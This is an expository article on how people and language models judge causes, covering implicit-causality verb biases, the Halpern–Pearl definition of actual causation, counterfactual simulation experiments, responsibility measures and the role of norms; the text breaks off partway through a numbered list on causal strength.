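A speaker can suggest a cause before giving any explanation. Most people who read "Gary scared Anna because..." expect to hear something about Gary, for example that he was violent. If the sentence starts "Gary feared Anna because...", they expect to hear about Anna. Only the verb has changed, so it must cause the difference.

Catherine Garvey and Alfonso Caramazza described this tendency in 1974 and named it *implicit causality*. Later researchers measured it for hundreds of verbs. Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, use scores that Evelyn Ferstl and colleagues published in 2011, after 96 people had completed sentences such as "John praised Mary because..." for 305 English verbs. The score for each verb is

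$$\text{bias} = 100\times\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number of completions about the grammatical subject (John) and $O$ the number about the object (Mary). If 20 completions were about John and 60 about Mary, the score would be −50. A verb that always led people to the subject would score 100.

### Beliefs about people or the meaning of the verb?

In 1983 the psychologists Roger Brown and Deborah Fish linked the bias to attribution. Verbs like "scare" and "fear" involve a person who has a feeling, the *experiencer*, and a person who provokes it, the *stimulus*. Gary is the stimulus when he scares Anna and the experiencer when he fears her, and people see the stimulus as the cause in both cases. Brown and Fish explained this with Kelley's covariation principle. Almost anyone can be afraid, but few people are frightening, so the frightening person seems to be the cause. They applied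 the same reasoning to actions. Almost anyone can receive help, but helpful people are rarer, so readers credit the helper.

This rule for actions has many exceptions. Solstad and Bott, in *Towards a Formal Theory of Explanatory Biases in Discourse*, give the example "John congratulated Mary because she won", where John acts but the cause is Mary's win. A defender of Brown and Fish could reply that people know congratulations usually follow an achievement. But someone who didn't know that wouldn't understand the word "congratulate", so it is hard to say whether this knowledge is a belief about people or part of the verb's meaning.

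Solstad and Bott favour an explanation based on the verb's meaning. In their account, a verb like "fascinate" or "admire" doesn't specify what it was about the stimulus that provoked the feeling, and people prefer to fill in that information. If so, these verbs should make people expect an explanation, and they do. Pan and Kehler, in *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?*, cite an earlier finding that about 60% of people's continuations were explanations after verbs with implicit causality, compared with about 24% after other verbs. For example, readers are more likely to wonder why after "Melissa detests the children" than after "Melissa babysits the children".

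The bias is also very consistent within a class of verbs. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 52 people completed German sentences. After "because", they mostly wrote about the subject of verbs like "fascinate" and the object of verbs like "admire". After "and so", both preferences reversed, as in "Mary fascinated Peter and so he asked her for an interview". The two groups of verbs formed separate clusters.

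The best evidence that beliefs affect the bias comes from changing the people while keeping the same verb. In another study from the 1970s, Garvey, Caramazza and Jack Yates found that the bias could shift with the relative status of the two people. Readers also use what they know about behaviour. In Pan and Kehler's example, "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" suggests that she detests them because they are rude, but "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla" doesn't suggest that she detests them because of where they live.

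The verb's meaning probably sets readers' initial expectation about who caused the event, since the bias is strong even when they know only the two people's first names. Beliefs about the people can then change that expectation. Testing language models is unlikely to settle how much the verb and these beliefs each contribute, because the models' training text contains both the verbs and people's beliefs about each other.

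### Two ways to test a language model

The quicker test compares the probabilities of two pronouns. The test sentence mentions a man and a woman, so "he" and "she" each refer to only one of them. *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2021) tested BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, on the sentence "the man admired the woman because ___ was there". BERT gave "she" a score of 0.97 and "he" 0.01, which fits the human preference for the object of "admire".

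That sentence alone is weak evidence of implicit causality, because the model might favour women, or whoever was mentioned last. The experimenter therefore also swaps the man and the woman and tries verbs that imply the subject is the cause. Implicit causality is the change in the pronouns' probabilities when the verb changes. Suppose that with "frightened" the model gave "she" a probability of 0.65 and "he" 0.30. It would still favour the woman, but the change of verb would have made "he" 30 times as likely.

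Kementchedjhieva and colleagues made 200 versions of each sentence with different names, counted how often each pronoun was more likely, and applied the formula used for people to the counts. Some of the models needed a complete sentence, so the researchers ended it with a nonsense word, as in "was a dax", to avoid hinting at the cause.

In the other test, the model completes the sentence freely and researchers record whom the completion is about. This takes more work, but it is closer to what people do in the original experiments, and human readers can judge whether the explanation makes sense.

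### Results before 2025

Davis and van Schijndel found the bias in English and Chinese models, but little or none in Spanish and Italian ones, although people show it in all four languages. Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, so a model of either language learns that a pronoun is unlikely in the subject position. To test this explanation, the researchers trained these models further on about 4,000 sentences with the missing pronouns put back. They alternated masculine and feminine pronouns so the sentences wouldn't teach the models which person a verb implies is the cause. The bias then appeared, so the models had apparently learned it already and the pronoun test had failed to detect it.

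Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared six English language models with people. The models' rank correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.22 for GPT and a medium-sized GPT-2 to 0.72 for two versions of ELECTRA. GPT-2 and BERT chose the object for almost every verb. Correcting for such general preferences raised GPT-2's correlation to 0.38.

They also tested what happens when the stated cause contradicts the verb. In "John criticised Mary because he was fed up", "criticised" suggests that Mary is the cause, but the explanation is about John. People take longer to understand such sentences. The researchers wrote matching and conflicting explanations for 99 verbs and had the models choose the pronoun. BERT, ELECTRA and a larger relative of BERT, which had the stronger verb biases, made more mistakes when the explanation conflicted with the verb. GPT and GPT-2 showed little difference.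 So a stronger verb bias can help a model match people on the simple test but also lead it to choose more wrong pronouns. However, the human experiment measured delay and this one measured errors, so the results don't show that the models were more easily misled than people.

Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, tested both GPT-2's choice of pronoun and the explanations it wrote. The model generally favoured the pronoun that people would, but performed at chance when the verb pointed to a female subject. The researchers then had it complete 1,000 sentences and asked three people to rate how reasonable each explanation was. Only 32% of the explanations averaged 4 or more out of 5, even though the researchers had removed repetitions and replaced offensive answers. In one poor completion, a woman surprised a man because of the black suit and tie he had on,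 which would make more sense if the man had surprised the woman. GPT-2's pronouns were closer to people's when the verb was common, but its explanations were no more reasonable for common verbs than for rarer ones.

The first chatbots showed a much stronger bias. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, complete 32 sentences 1,000 times each. ChatGPT referred to the object in 95% of completions after verbs like "fear" and in none after verbs like "scare", compared with 89% and 1% for Vicuna. Both models separated the verbs more sharply than people do, although the comparison is rough because Cai and colleagues had altered some of the original sentences. The result held when they left out sentences the models could have seen in published papers.

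Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, scored 20 language models on how closely the proportions of their different answers matched people's, with 100 meaning identical proportions. A bias stronger than people's therefore lowers the score, as a weaker one does. On implicit causality, the scores ranged from 71 to 80. GPT-4o got 75, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 80.

These scores are hard to interpret because they don't show whether a model's bias was too strong or too weak. Suppose people refer to the object 80% of the time after a certain verb. By the study's formula (with logarithms to base 2), a model that always refers to the object scores about 89. A model that picks the subject or the object at random scores about 93, although it has no bias.

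### What further training changes

The chatbots differed from earlier models in both size and *instruction tuning*, which is further training on requests and good responses to them. The 2025 benchmark by Kankowski and colleagues tested ten models without instruction tuning on completing German sentences. Nine of them distinguished verbs like "fascinate" from verbs like "admire" after "and so", but only the largest German-only model distinguished them after "because". When the sentence could continue in any way, people preferred to give an explanation, but none of the models shared this preference.

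*Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, by Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, compared four models before and after instruction tuning. The largest, Mistral-NeMo with 12 billion parameters, came closest to people. After "admired ... because", the tuned version wrote about the object 96.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for people. After "admired ... and so", it wrote about the subject 96.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people.

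Tuning had an even larger effect on how often the models gave explanations. When a sentence broke off at a comma, people continued with an explanation about 81% of the time, the untuned models 15% to 17% of the time, and the tuned Mistral 93% of the time. But tuning did not produce an explanation bias in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had shown no sign of distinguishing the verbs before tuning. The researchers concluded that tuning strengthens what a model has already learned about verbs but can't substitute for that learning. They also suggested that the tuning texts contain more explicit causes than ordinary writing does, in which case the models may have learned only a surface pattern.

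Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, found a much weaker bias in four tuned models, including GPT-4o. They used two people of the same gender and no "because". After "John infuriated Bill", the next sentence is more likely to be about John than it is after "John praised Bill". If the next sentence begins with "He", people lean further towards John after either verb, because speakers tend to use pronouns for the subject. The closest match to people came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering yes-or-no questions:

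| Difference in how often the subject is chosen (percentage points) | People | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Infuriated" rather than "praised", no pronoun given | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| "Infuriated" rather than "praised", pronoun given | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| Pronoun rather than none, after verbs like "infuriated" | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Pronoun rather than none, after verbs like "praised" | 35.2 | 31 |

The model's response to the pronoun was about as strong as people's, but its response to the verb was less than half as strong. The other models and ways of asking mostly matched people less closely. Free completion, the task the human participants had done, gave the worst match.

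Whether language models have a stronger or a weaker bias than people therefore depends on the sentences and on how the experimenter asks. The answer may also be different for the leading models of 2026, on which no one seems to have published such a test.

### From likely causes to actual ones

A model that continues "Gary feared Anna because..." with "she" has learned who is usually the cause when one person fears another. It doesn't need to work out anything about Gary himself. He might be afraid because he is ill or because someone has lied to him about Anna, and a model could give the right pronoun without being able to follow either story. GPT-2's poor explanations show that a model can be much better at choosing the pronoun than at explaining the event.

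Pan and Kehler came closer to testing the rest of the event. They combined two kinds of verb with two kinds of description, so that Melissa either detests or babysits children who either are rude or live in La Jolla. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o whether the sentence explains why she does so. The models gave the description as the reason almost only when Melissa detests children who are rude. Neither the verb nor the description was enough by itself, so the models must have used the two together.

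Another test checked for the inference without asking a question, by adding "and I don't know why" to each sentence and measuring how probable the addition was. For small Llama models, the addition was less probable after "detests" if the description had already given a reason. For GPT-2 there was no reliable difference.

These results show more than a preference for one pronoun, but rudeness is such a common reason for disliking someone that a model could have learned the connection from text. A harder test would explain earlier in the story that Melissa has an unusual reason, then check whether the model prefers it to the usual one.

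## Judging causes by imagining what would otherwise have happened

A verb can suggest who usually causes a certain kind of event, but to judge what caused one particular event, people often imagine the same situation without the suspected cause. If Maria's report would have been on time but for the late sales figures, the late figures caused the delay. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. It depends on a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different.

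The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if she hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, though almost anyone watching would call it a cause.

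### A definition that allows for backups

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of a token cause that is meant to handle such cases, and it has gone through three main versions. All of them start from a causal model whose rules, called *structural equations*, leave nothing to chance. For the bottle, let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw and 0 if they don't. Let $SH$ and $BH$ be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and $BS$ be 1 if it shatters. The equations are:

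$$SH = ST \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

In words, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

In Halpern's 2015 version, which is the simplest, $X = x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if $X$ had taken some other value $x'$ while some set of other variables, $W$, kept the values $w$ that they actually had.
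3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, it is:

$$(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\;W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

Here $M$ is the causal model and $u$ is the background circumstances. The square brackets contain the values we set by hand, and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome doesn't happen. If $W$ is empty, this is the but-for test. The definition extends that test by letting us hold some facts fixed.

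| | $ST$ | $BT$ | $SH$ | $BH$ | $BS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and $BH$ stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw (third row). Billy's throw is not a cause, because as long as Suzy throws, the bottle shatters with or without his throw, whatever other facts we hold fixed.

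The earlier versions also let us imagine things that didn't happen, such as Billy not throwing his rock. Whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy's throw. But it depends on Billy's throw if we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, so those versions needed an extra condition to avoid counting his throw as a cause. Even with that condition, they gave some odd answers. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. The 2015 version does not, because he would have survived without the antidote if everything else had stayed the same.

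The 2015 version's advantage here comes with a drawback in another case, where lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both (a conjunctive structure), each is a cause. If either was enough (a disjunctive structure), only the two together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". In ordinary speech we would probably say that both caused the fire, which is also what the earlier versions imply.

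Holding facts fixed can also mean imagining a strange world. In the third row of the table, Billy throws with perfect aim and nothing gets in the way, yet his rock doesn't hit the bottle. In *Responsibility and Blame*, which builds on the first version, Chockler and Halpern had remarked that one may not want to allow exactly this combination.

A more basic difficulty is that the answer depends on which variables we include. With only $ST$, $BT$ and $BS$, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, so we can't distinguish them with any version of the definition. Halpern and Pearl accept this. They hold that a causal claim is always relative to a model, and that people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model describes the situation better. That seems reasonable, but it means we can't settle such a dispute with the definition alone, because whoever adds "Billy's rock hits the bottle"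 to the model has already decided that hitting the bottle matters.

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one. Philosophers and AI researchers have nevertheless written dozens of papers that try to improve on this definition, according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021).

### Which alternatives people imagine

The formal definition allows us to change any variable, but people are more selective about what they imagine changing. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed in *The Simulation Heuristic* that people answer many questions about causes and probabilities by simulating events in their heads and noticing how easily the simulation reaches a given result. For example, a friend might judge whether a remark caused a couple's quarrel by imagining the evening without it.

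In one example, two travellers share a car to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students who answered, 96% thought the second man would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights and did. The difference is that it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

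Kahneman and Tversky then looked at what people change when they undo an event. Students read about Mr Jones, who was killed when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version, he had taken an unusual route home. In the other, he had left work unusually early. About 60 students read each version and completed the family's thought, "If only...". The numbers who changed each feature first were:

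| What the student changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |
| His stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

When students imagined how Mr Jones could have been saved, they changed his route, or the time he left, far more often when it had been unusual than when it had been normal. They more readily restored what was normal than introduced an exception. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to skiing, where going down from a peak is easier than climbing back up. The same preference affects which cause people name. Nobody imagined Mr Jones reaching the junction two or three seconds earlier, although this seems plausible and would have saved him. People apparently don't replace one arbitrary value, such as the exact moment he arrived, with another.

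People also tend to imagine changes to whatever they are thinking about. In another version, the teenager had a name, Tom, and had grabbed the car keys during a quarrel at home. Of the students who completed the thought for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene of the accident, while only 28% of those who completed it for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all.

In *The Rational Imagination* (2005), which discusses many later experiments, the psychologist Ruth Byrne describes other regularities. People more readily imagine undoing actions than failures to act, controllable events than uncontrollable ones, and the latest event in a series than earlier ones. If Maria gets stuck in traffic on the way to the airport, then stops for coffee and misses her flight, all three tendencies lead people to imagine her skipping the coffee, even though lighter traffic might also have got her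 there in time.

### Removing a ball and replaying the collision

Kahneman and Tversky described mental simulation only in words. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, turned the idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. Participants watched short overhead clips in which ball A collided with ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. They rated how much A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so.

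The model makes its prediction as follows:

1. It takes ball A out of the scene.
2. It replays the clip with the same physics. From the moment when the balls would have collided, it also turns ball B very slightly in a random direction at each step. This noise represents people's uncertainty about where B would have gone.
3. It repeats the replay 1,000 times and counts how often the outcome differs from what actually happened.

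The result is the probability that the candidate cause $C$ made a difference to whether the outcome $e$ occurred:

$$P_W(C\to e)=P(e'\neq e\mid S,\ \text{remove}(C))$$

$S$ is everything that happened in the clip, and $e'$ is the outcome in the replay. In one clip, ball B missed the gate, but it went through in 572 of the 1,000 replays without ball A. The model therefore gives a probability of about 0.57 that A prevented B from going through.

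In a first study with 18 clips, 41 people judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, and 41 others judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96. However, the clips also differed in how the balls actually moved, so people might have based their causal judgments on the motion they saw.

The next experiment, with 82 people, ruled this out by using pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In one pair, A knocked B aside and B missed the gate. When a brick stood where it would have blocked B anyway, people said that A had not prevented B from going in. When the brick stood out of B's way, they said that A had. Their judgments also depended on whether a "teleport" that could have carried B to the gate was switched on. Across all 18 clips, people's counterfactual answers again closely predicted their causal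 ones, with a correlation of 0.95.

These pairs are strong evidence against any theory in which people look only at what actually happened. *Process theories*, for example, hold that a physical process connects a cause to its effect by passing on something like force. But the force that A passed to B was the same in both clips of a pair.

The experiment gave less clear evidence on whether people think of counterfactuals without being prompted. Everyone answered both causal and counterfactual questions. The correlation was 0.99 for those who answered the counterfactual questions first and 0.92 for those who answered the causal questions first. The first group had also seen each clip replayed without ball A, which may have made them think more about the counterfactual.

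Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues tested this in *Eye-tracking causality* by recording where people looked. Thirty people watched the clips, ten for each of three questions: whether A had caused or prevented the outcome, whether B would have gone in without A, and how close B had come to the middle of the gate. The researchers counted eye movements before the collision that landed along the path B would have taken without A. These made up 23% of eye movements for the question about causes, 22% for the question about what B would have done without A, and 6% for the question about how close B had come to the middle. The percentage was this high for the question about causes even though its instructions avoided mentioning what would have happened.

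Before the collision, there was no outcome to imagine differently, so these people may just have been predicting where B would go. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that people collected this information early because they would need it later to compare with the actual outcome. This is plausible, and the people who looked along that path more often also gave causal judgments that fitted the model better. But everyone knew the question in advance and saw each clip twice, so the results show how people prepare for a question about causes, and people may not do the same whenever they see a collision.

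### When causes and counterfactuals come apart

People's judgments about what caused an outcome sometimes differ from their judgments about what would have prevented it, so causal judgments can't only be judgments about what would have happened otherwise. David Mandel found in 2003 that people picked events that were necessary for an outcome when they said how it could have been undone, but events that were sufficient for it in the circumstances when they said what had caused it. Mr Jones's accident also suggests this difference. Many students undid it by changing his route, but Kahneman and Tversky assumed that the natural cause was the drugged driver.

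The same gap can arise with billiard balls. Suppose ball B hits ball A, which knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. If A had not been there, B would probably have hit E and knocked it in anyway. So A made little difference to *whether* E went in, although A was clearly involved in knocking it in.

Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that people also care about *how* the outcome came about, and that a counterfactual can capture this as well. Instead of removing ball A, the model moves its starting position very slightly and checks whether E would have gone in at a different time or place. If so, A affected how it happened. Another test removes all the other candidates and asks whether this one would have been enough alone. For some of the clips with two candidate causes, the model gives these values:

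| What happens | Candidate | Affected whether | Affected how | Enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B hits A, and A hits E into the gate | A | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A and B hit E together, and either would have been enough | Each | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 or 1 |
| A hits E just before B would have | A | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B knocks A out of E's way | B | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |

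The third case is the Suzy and Billy example with balls instead of rocks. Removing A makes little difference to whether E goes in, but A affected how E went in and would have been enough on its own. Removing B changes nothing, not even the time E goes in, so B isn't a cause.

To predict how much people will see a candidate as the cause, the model combines the three values:

$$\text{responsibility}=\alpha+P_{DM}\,(\beta_1P_W+\beta_2P_H+\beta_3P_S)$$

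$P_{DM}$ is the probability that removing the candidate would have changed the outcome in any detail. The other three values are the columns of the table, and $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ come from fitting the model to people's answers. Gerstenberg and colleagues also describe a fourth value, which measures how well the causal link would have survived small changes in the other candidates. In their clips, it was too similar to the first of those three to test separately.

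In an experiment with 32 clips like these, people's judgments were sensitive to the different aspects of causation, and the model fitted those judgments better than one that used only features of what had actually happened. This partly answers Mandel, because if "cause" covers all three questions and "undo" only the first, the two kinds of judgment should sometimes disagree. But the theory is also harder to refute, because each new question adds a weight that the researchers can adjust to fit people's judgments.

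Other evidence suggests that people's causal judgments often depend most on whether the outcome would have happened anyway. In experiments by Chang (2009), a toy train ran into a house of cards after someone had either pushed it or opened a gate to let it through. Participants gave the person higher causal ratings when the cards would otherwise have stayed up. Pushing and opening the gate got similar ratings, although only pushing transfers force to the train.

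Balls are a convenient case because people know roughly how they move and can watch everything that happens. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) extends the approach to omissions and to people's understanding of the social world. In these cases the simulation depends more on what the observer already believes, so two people who reason in the same way can name different causes. Maria's manager may imagine that without the training day she would have finished on Friday, while a colleague who knows how late the figures came may imagine her still working on Sunday.

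### Sharing responsibility for one outcome

In many group decisions, no single person makes a difference. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, changing any one vote would leave the result as it was. Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to give each cause a *degree of responsibility* in such cases:

$$\text{responsibility}=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

$N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one cause. If the vote was 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before any one remaining voter could change the result. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, nothing has to change, so each of the six voters in the majority has a responsibility of 1. People who voted for the loser have none. In an election won by 1,001 votes to 0, each voter's responsibility is 1/501.

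The same rule applies to Maria's report. If the late figures and the training day were each enough to delay it, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If both were needed to delay it, each has a responsibility of 1.

These numbers are not shares of a fixed total. In the 6–5 vote they add up to 6. A voter's responsibility falls when enough other people vote the same way to make that vote unnecessary, not when other people's votes are needed too.

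*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure has matched how people allocate responsibility, but only qualitatively. People may well hold a voter less responsible after a landslide without putting the figure at exactly 1/6. Some of the measure's values also look doubtful. Suzy's responsibility for the bottle is 1/2, because one thing, Billy's throw, would have to change before the outcome depended on her. But only her rock hit the bottle, and it isn't clear why Billy's throw should halve her responsibility.

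The measure uses the first version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows us to imagine other people voting differently. Under the 2015 version, no single voter is a cause of an 11–0 win, but any six voters together are, because the result would have changed if they had voted the other way.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging a person's responsibility over the situations that person thought possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others have no responsibility, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure includes intentions, so "blame" here is narrower than moral criticism.

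### Language models and a box too heavy to lift

A language model can use these tests only if it can work out what would otherwise have happened. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, tested this with arithmetic. They asked GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 whether various numbers were divisible by 6, then asked again under an assumption that could be false, such as that 10 is divisible by 3. GPT-3.5-turbo was nearly perfect on the plain questions but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong. GPT-4 made few mistakes on either kind.

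A model may answer counterfactual questions well but not use counterfactuals when it assigns blame. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested this in *Actual or counterfactual?* with a task from an earlier study of people. Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength, which is the most force they can produce, and an effort, which is the percentage of that strength they use. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

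An invented example shows why failures are revealing. Maria and her manager try to lift a box that weighs 8:

| | Strength | Effort | Force | Chance that more effort would have lifted the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Manager | 10 | 40% | 4 | 85% |

The last column follows the researchers' method, which is to hold the other person's force fixed and count how many higher levels of effort, in steps of one percentage point, would have been enough. The manager needed to reach only 50%, but Maria couldn't have tried any harder.

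Maria gets slightly more of the blame if it goes to whoever produced less force, but the manager gets more if it depends on effort. The case against him is even stronger if blame also depends on what each of them could have changed. Xiang and colleagues compared seven such rules for assigning blame. The one that best predicted people's judgments averaged how hard each contestant had tried and how easily each could have changed the outcome with a different level of effort.

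The researchers asked ten language models to rate each contestant's blame or credit from 0 to 10. They then correlated the ratings with the predictions of each rule. Here are the results for force and for the rule that best fits people:

| | Failure: force | Failure: people's rule | Success: force | Success: people's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
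| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the lift failed, the ratings of seven of the ten models followed force more closely than any other rule. When it succeeded, both rules predicted most models' ratings about equally well, so the successes don't show which rule a model was using. The models' ratings were also close to people's for successes and differed mainly for failures. Larger models tended to be closer to people on failures as well, but most of them still followed force more.

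GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B assigned *more* blame to contestants for producing more force. They may have given a high number to whoever contributed most, as if the question were about credit rather than blame.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be worse at imagining how more effort could have turned a failure into a success than at imagining the reverse. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt stated each contestant's force as a number, so a model could rate people by that number without simulating anything. Asking the models directly whether more effort would have lifted the box would help separate the two explanations. If a model answers correctly and still blames the weaker contestant, it can imagine the alternative but gives it too little weight.

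All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026. If newer models still have the habit, it could matter to anyone who uses one to review a failed project, because the person who produced least may have been the only one who couldn't have done more, like Maria with the box.

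## How norms and expectations decide which cause is named

When someone drops a lit match in a dry forest, the resulting fire depends on both the match and the oxygen in the air. Both pass the but-for test, and the Halpern–Pearl definition counts both as causes. Yet people say the match caused the fire, and hardly anyone would mention the oxygen. Psychologists use the term *causal selection* for naming one of several known causes as "the" cause.

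Oxygen seems a poor answer when someone asks what caused a fire, because it is always there. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, reverse the example by imagining a place where people strike matches all the time but oxygen is rarely present. If a fire started there, people would probably say that the oxygen caused it.

### Abnormal conditions

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published *norm theory*, an account of what makes an event seem abnormal. They argued that people compare an event not only with what they expected beforehand but also with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind. The event seems abnormal when these alternatives come easily and differ from what happened. Maria may expect nothing in particular from her train journey, but if the train stops in a tunnel for an hour, she will think of the days when it didn't. Kahneman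 and Miller also held that a cause has to be something that could easily have been otherwise, which rules out oxygen as the cause of a fire.

In the same year, Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski used a similar idea to reinterpret Kelley's three questions. In their view, people use the answers to work out which condition was abnormal, then name that condition as the cause. If other men don't trip over Joan's feet, Ralph is unusual. If Ralph doesn't trip over other partners, Joan is unusual. If he has never tripped over her before, something about this evening is unusual.

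An event can be abnormal in two ways. It breaks a statistical norm if it is rare, like a sunny winter in Oregon, and a prescriptive norm if it ought not to happen. Lying is common but still breaks a prescriptive norm.

### The professor and the pens

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser showed in 2008 that prescriptive norms affect judgments of cause. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite repeated reminders. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

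The two acts contributed equally and neither was rare, but people tended to say that the professor caused the problem. When Jonathan Phillips and colleagues later changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, people were significantly less inclined to name the professor.

In 2009, Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby tested a case in which the two kinds of norm conflict. In their version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors weren't allowed to but always did. People still tended to name the professor as the cause, so the rule mattered more than the habit. People who disagree about a rule also disagree about causes. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that opponents of abortion were more likely than its supporters to see a doctor who performs one as the cause of what follows.

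### How one person's wrongdoing affects another's causality

In the American case of *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller did not cause the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, found the same pattern in ordinary judgments. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and trigger a motion detector that goes off only when two people are present. Participants saw Suzy as less of a cause if Billy wasn't supposed to be there, although her behaviour was the same.

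Rare events had the same effect. In one scenario, Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and the total of two dice is high enough. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People gave the coin less credit for the win when he had needed more than 11 (a chance of 1 in 36) than when he had needed more than 2 (35 in 36). When either heads or a high enough roll was enough to win, the odds of the roll did not change how much credit people gave the coin.

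Kominsky and colleagues explain this by *sufficiency*, whether a cause would have been enough to bring about the outcome. The sale of the gunpowder was enough to injure the child only because the relatives hid it badly. Because this was negligent, people easily imagine them hiding it well, in which case the sale would have harmed nobody. If the relatives had done nothing wrong, people would be less likely to imagine them acting differently, and the sale would seem to lead more reliably to the injury.

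### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues turned these ideas into a number. They suggest that people judge whether C caused an outcome by repeatedly imagining how things might have gone:

1. They imagine C either happening or not happening. The more normal C is, the more often they imagine it happening.
2. When they imagine C not happening, they check whether it was necessary, that is, whether the outcome would have failed to occur with the other causes as they were.
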